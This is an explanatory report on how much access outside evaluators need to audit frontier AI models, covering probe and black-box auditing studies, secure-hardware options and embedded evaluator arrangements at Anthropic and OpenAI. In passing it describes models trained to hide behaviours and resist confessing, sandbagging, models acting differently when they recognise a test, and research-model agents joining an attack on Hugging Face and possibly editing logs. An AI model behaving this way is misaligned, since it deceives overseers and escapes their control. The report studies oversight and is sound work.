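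Even with white-box access, an evaluator can't learn from a trained model why its developers made the choices they did, which matters when the law considers intent (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*). Checking whether a benchmark was in the training data, or whether the developer ignored a bad internal result, requires outside-the-box access. Training data without the model isn't enough either, since the same data can produce models that behave differently.

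### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues gave five reasons why black-box audits fall short:

- There are too many possible inputs, so auditors have to guess which ones matter.
- Auditors can't study a system's parts separately, for instance the model without its filters.
- Results depend on how auditors word their tests, and a developer who knows the tests can fix those answers and leave the underlying fault.
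- A model's explanation of its own decision is often not the real reason.
- Finding a failure gives little help in repairing it.

They argued that white-box methods can find failures more efficiently and might also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is a model that flatters users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would have no basis for treating the two differently.

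That test would rarely give a clear result. A capable model almost certainly registers a user's stated politics, since it needs to understand the message, but that doesn't mean it acts on them. A classifier that finds nothing may just be too weak.

The blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024), by a professional algorithm auditor, rejects all five reasons. It argues that an audit has to decide whether something is going wrong, and that the engineers who repair the problem should find its cause. The author also avoids guessing at inputs by using all the available records of how a system treated real people.

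This is a good answer for a hiring or credit system that has already made thousands of decisions. It doesn't help with an unreleased model, which has no such history, or with a harm that must not happen even once. The objection about separate parts has weakened since 2024 because some black-box evaluators can now test a model with its filters off.

Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the necessary minimum. It tests the system that people will use, reveals fewer trade secrets and works the same way on every provider's model. A probe, by contrast, has to be retrained for each model, so scores from two providers' models may not be comparable.

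They also write that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That claim is too strong for current models, which can recognise a test and behave differently during it. It also holds only if the provider serves evaluators and customers the same system.

### What later tests of the argument found

The sandbagging game supports Casper and colleagues on black-box tests but offers only limited support for probes. A probe detected deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but the harmless models' odd habits also triggered false alarms, and the blue team found the results hard to trust. Some other methods looked promising afterwards, when the researchers already knew the answers, but this is much weaker evidence than success in the game.

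In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison and got the opposite ranking. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and to avoid admitting it. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

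The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many document openings, which the target continued as plain text, without the usual chat format. On the models that were easiest to investigate, white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

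Steering models towards honesty lowered overall success the most, to 22.3%. The steered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of this model, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a tool that breaks activations into more readable features, the agent found it in 8 of 16, because the features pointed to AI policy and the agent then asked about that. But with the document-continuation tool, and no access to internals, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

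These results don't show that black-box tools are better in general. The continuation tool did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, which is the format it asks them to produce. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind added more than 2.1 points. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator might get more out of noisy internal data. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often ignored useful tools or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence.

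Other comparisons are also mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, cites work in which probes matched or beat black-box monitors at catching models that deliberately give false answers to unsafe requests. It also cites AuditBench as a case where white-box methods did not help.

### How much access, data and compute an audit needs

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) examines whether an auditor can make up for limited access with more data or computing power. The researchers trained detectors for three audit tasks, varying how much of the model each detector could read, how many examples it had and how large the detector was.

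They scored two of the tasks by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Deeper access | More data | Larger detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups | Cuts the error by 0.01–0.03 | Cuts it by 0.04–0.10, except with small detectors | Cuts it by 0.02–0.10 |
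| Detect that a developer reported the answer to a different input | Adds about 0.19 to an AUROC of 0.50 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Detect a language model's lies | The layer nearest the output adds 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without internals, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with the most data |

The fairness result makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so the auditor needs more of them. This supports black-box auditors in their main work. In the second task, the false answer was always plausible, so the detector could not identify it without seeing more than the answer. Developers could in principle fake activations too, but Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing an answer.

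For detecting lies, more example transcripts could make up for most of the missing access. A detector that could read only the text scored between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. An evaluator who wants to detect lies should therefore ask for one layer near the output before negotiating for all of them, although one of the four models, Mistral, kept benefiting from deeper layers.

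The detectors scored highly only on the kind of lie in their training examples, where the model was instructed to deceive. With full access and the most data, the average score was 0.99 on those lies and 0.67 on other kinds. On one of the other kinds, in which a model under pressure picks an answer it wouldn't normally give, the detectors for two models did no better than guessing. More training data often slightly lowered scores on the other kinds.

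The instruction to deceive may also have made internal access look more useful than it is. The detector wasn't given the instruction, but the model was, so the activations could contain traces of it. A probe might be detecting the instruction to lie, which wouldn't help with a model that lies without being told to.

The first two tasks used small classifiers with five inputs, so their numbers don't apply to language models. Better detectors might also achieve more with the same access. The finding that the most useful resource depends on the question is more likely to hold up than any individual figure.

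Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to the API did not. The training data is a form of outside-the-box access, so the result can't be credited to the weights alone.

These studies support Casper and colleagues' claim that black-box tests can't establish that a model is harmless, especially if the model or its developer might be hiding something. They don't show that examining the model's internals can establish it either. For now, a probe is best used to select runs for closer review, as in OpenAI's layered monitoring, where other checks follow it. Fine-tuning is the best-supported addition to black-box capability tests, and it doesn't require anyone to interpret the model's internals.

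### The least access for each question

The entries below show the minimum access needed. Deeper access may give a faster or more certain answer, but arranging it safely takes extra work from both the evaluator and the developer.

| Question | Least access that can answer it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What does the released product do for customers? | Black-box, through an ordinary account | Misses rare failures |
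| What can the model do if nothing blocks it? | Black-box, with safeguards off | The model may hold back |
| Does the model write that it suspects a test or plans to cheat? | Black-box, with raw reasoning | The model may not write it down |
| Does a system treat two groups differently? | Black-box, with many queries | Needs representative inputs |
| How likely is one short, specific answer? | Grey-box, with token probabilities | Covers one wording in one context |
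| Is the model hiding an ability? | Grey-box, with fine-tuning | Honest models may improve too |
| Can customers train the safeguards away? | Grey-box, with fine-tuning | Depends on the training data tried |
| Is a plausible reply a lie? | Grey-box, with one layer of activations | Unreliable on new kinds of lies |
| Did the reported answer come from the input that the evaluator sent? | Grey-box, and more reliably with several layers | Tested only on small classifiers |
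| Which inputs can a gradient-guided attack find? | White-box, with gradients | Finding none doesn't prove safety |
| Which internal process caused a behaviour? | White-box, with activations that the evaluator can change | Explanations are hard to verify |
| Did the model train on the test? | Outside-the-box, with training data | Reworded copies are hard to find |
| Is the model free of a dangerous behaviour on every possible input? | No level of access is enough today | Testing covers only some inputs, and nobody can fully explain a large model |

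## Giving outside evaluators deeper access

An evaluator who wants to fine-tune a closed model or read its activations needs help from the developer, who keeps the weights. The developer has good reason to be careful, because it cannot get stolen weights back, and an evaluator who learns how it trains its models could take the method to a competitor. Evaluators worry that the developer will learn the test questions, supply incomplete data or decide which findings are published.

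### Five places to run the harness

| Where the harness runs | Who sees the test questions | Who holds the weights | Who controls the logs | What each side must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's servers, public API | Evaluator and provider | Developer | Evaluator, with separate logs at the provider | The evaluator trusts the model name that comes back. The developer trusts the evaluator no more than any customer |
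| Evaluator's servers, special API | Evaluator and developer | Developer | Evaluator, with separate logs at the developer | The evaluator trusts that it got the version it asked for. The developer trusts the evaluator to contain a model with fewer safeguards |
| Developer's cluster | Evaluator, and usually the developer | Developer | Developer | The evaluator trusts the logs. The developer trusts that the evaluator's code won't leak weights |
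| Third party's secure environment | Evaluator, and possibly the operator | Operator, ideally as an encrypted copy | Operator | Both trust the operator and its hardware |
| Developer's offices | Evaluator and developer | Developer | Developer | The evaluator trusts that the data is complete. The developer trusts its visitors to keep secrets |

A special API gives evaluators an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, or extra outputs such as raw reasoning. It is the best arrangement for most dangerous-capability tests because the evaluator keeps the expected answers, the scorer and the transcripts. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each used this or a similar arrangement to give METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

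If an agent escapes a harness on the evaluator's servers, the evaluator's own network is most exposed. When the harness runs in the developer's cluster instead, an escaped agent may find the developer's internal services, such as the package server at OpenAI, so the developer's security staff have to take part in the test.

The evaluator also gives up its own record there. One remedy is to hash the harness and scenario files before the visit and, at the end of each day, take out only the latest value of the log's hash chain. A hash of a large log reveals nothing useful about its contents, so the developer has little reason to object.

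Some reviews need no harness. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read a version of an Anthropic risk report with five passages missing from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. This is the simplest form of outside-the-box access, and it lets a reviewer check the company's reasoning but not the experiments behind it.

### Running code on a model without copying it

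One way to build de facto white-box access, which lets an evaluator analyse a model without taking the weights away, has four steps:

1. The evaluator writes the analysis code and tries it on a small public model.
2. The developer runs the code beside the real weights, in a sandbox with no egress.
3. A filter checks the size and format of the result.
4. The evaluator receives the result, with hashes of the code and the weights that produced it.

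The third step is the hard one, because the data an evaluator wants can be larger than the weights. The example model from the discussion of activations, with 80 layers of 8,192 numbers, would have roughly 70 billion weights, or 140 GB at 2 bytes each. The activations from three 40,000-token runs take up 156 GB, so a size limit that let them out would also let out the entire model.

The activations therefore have to stay inside. Probe scores for all 1,000 runs of the running example take up only 80 MB, and smuggling out the weights would take about 1,750 files of that size. But a size limit protects only the weights, since a few lines of text can describe a model's architecture or a training method. The developer will still want a person to read whatever is sent out.

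Human review slows the work down. An interpretability researcher may want to look at one result, change the code and try again dozens of times a day. Releasing small numerical results automatically, with human review for text, would keep most of that speed.

### What secure hardware and encryption can do

Recent data-centre chips from NVIDIA support secure enclaves, protected areas designed to stop even the machine's administrator from reading their contents. The hardware also signs an attestation, a statement of which software is running. In principle, the developer can load encrypted weights, the evaluator can load encrypted questions, and the enclave releases only the scores that both have agreed to share.

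OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and AISI. In place of secret material, they used public biology questions and GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The trial showed that the procedure works with these substitutes, but not that it would work for a model spread across many machines, with an agent that makes 50 calls and needs its own sandbox.

An attestation also doesn't prove that the developer loaded the same model that it sells or uses internally. To check this, the evaluator needs a hash of that model's weights from another source. Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves by tampering with the hardware, and the developer has the best opportunity to do that when the enclave runs in its own cluster.

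Fully homomorphic encryption avoids the need for a trusted chip because the computer calculates on encrypted data without decrypting it. However, it requires far too much computation for large models. Even if it made each call only 1,000 times slower, which is optimistic, a 12-second call would take more than three hours and a run of 50 calls about a week. Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights. They could expose a developer who reported the answer to a different input, but they also require too much computation for long agent runs on the largest models.

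Outside evaluators have gained deeper access to frontier models through special APIs, company laptops, vetted staff and contracts. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of a leading model that used an enclave to hide the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer.

### Six days on site at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how the terms of a visit affect its findings. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days between 29 July and 16 August 2026. The only payment they took was about $400,000 in API credits for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they were investigating.

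OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. During the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way contains mostly attackers, so it couldn't show how many agents on the message board had stayed out of the attack. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some were already in the first set, so the combined set had about 1,300.

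The team could then check whether the data was complete. It drew 100 random messages from the board, looked for the action that had written each one, and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. On the third visit, the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that directed hundreds of others.

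The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request each dataset and rely on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the datasets. Because they had no access to the research model, they could study what it had done but couldn't test what would have made it stop.

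OpenAI also raised the team's computing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, reading them all once would take 2.7 hours at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. On a two-day visit, a higher limit lets a team change its question and start again more often.

The agreed scope left out more than gaps in the data did. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier and later misconduct. METR had no transcripts from the later days, so it couldn't rule out that agents eventually managed to edit their logs. The seven agreed questions also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded, so the public has only OpenAI's account of those points.

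OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model, and it limited the public report to 30 quotations from raw reasoning, while the private report has over 100. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions. The redactions therefore limited readers' ability to check the conclusions more than the investigators' ability to reach them.

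METR also acknowledges that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside evaluators in. This influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. No contract term would remove this pressure.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for weeks or months, can examine training and internal use while there is still time to make changes.

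In September 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

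Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it finds them justified.

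The first large test of METR's access was less open. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks from 12 August and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, as OpenAI could in July. The work began two months before Anthropic announced the narrower terms, which may explain the difference.

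METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR could share that conclusion freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows where the argument has gaps, but readers can't judge whether the missing evidence supports a factor of two.

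A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full text. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish something, but not a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee.

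### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, describes narrower access through four pilots, each with its own subject and a limited set of materials. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

| Evaluator and host | Scope | Terms for publication |
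|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto, and redactions only in categories fixed in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against human control, from training to internal use | Two public reports. OpenAI may ask to redact evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitors planned | OpenAI's general terms |
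| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Editorial control, but nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, has the longest of the OpenAI pilots whose length is public. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a term that bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule prevents errors based on one person's recollection, but it also lets OpenAI block an employee's criticism when no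 document supports it.

The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are the most detailed. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many old transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides on every request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce receives computing power, equipment and a workspace, but no payment.

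The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, even though it may examine at least one. The main participant in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model, so under these terms Transluce couldn't have published findings about that model.

Transluce itself calls the arrangement "not comparable" to employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. That seems fair, since Goodfire is an interpretability company helping OpenAI debug its training, which is useful but isn't an independent check. METR has more freedom. Within the chosen training run, it sets its own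 priorities and can sample intermediate versions of the model.

### What the law expects

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, it calls for developers to have independent outside evaluators run tests before release, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

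After releasing a model, developers should give enough outside evaluators free access to its strongest version, that version's visible reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers should not train on the evaluators' questions or results without permission.

A special API can meet most of these requirements. Charnock and colleagues note that the code calls for "appropriate access" without defining it in practical terms, which leaves the developer to decide much about access to activations, fine-tuning and training data. The rules on access after release also wouldn't apply to a model the developer never sells.

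Developers are writing their procedures to fit such rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the European code and California's law on frontier AI. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has presented its embedded teams as legally required, and a company can withdraw voluntary access more easily than mandatory access.

### Independence against confidentiality

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't send its examiners away. METR is also small, and it has ties to AI companies that might require an accountant to refuse an audit: some of its staff have close friends at these companies, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts employees of some of them.

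The objection about authority is correct. An evaluator can report publicly that a company cut off its access, which would harm the company, but much less than losing a licence would harm a bank. The objection about ties is harder to act on, because few people can judge a frontier training run and many of them know each other. Evaluators can help by refusing payment and equity and by publishing every conflict of interest.

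The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable too. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) describes two measures under discussion: company employees would watch the embedded teams at work, and nobody embedded at one developer could work at another at the same time. The restriction on working at two developers seems acceptable if it applies to individuals and not to whole organisations, since METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Having company employees watch the teams would do more harm, because an employee is less likely to describe a safety problem in front of a company observer.

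Delays before evaluators publish their findings need a fixed end. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is normal for a security flaw that others could exploit, but a finding that a company ignored its own alerts doesn't need one because it gives attackers nothing to use.

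Reuters also cites a person familiar with past dealings who points out that the information a company considers most valuable is often the information needed to judge a model's risk. Narrow redaction categories can't fully solve this, because a conclusion may depend on details of training and architecture. Giving the unredacted findings to a second reader can help. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, although that committee is part of OpenAI's own structure.

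A public body with technical staff, such as AISI, would be a better choice. AISI already works with Anthropic on the security of its models, so it could read the full METR assessment and say publicly whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. Every extra reader makes a leak more likely, but a few vetted officials would add little risk because METR's staff and many Anthropic employees have already seen the document.
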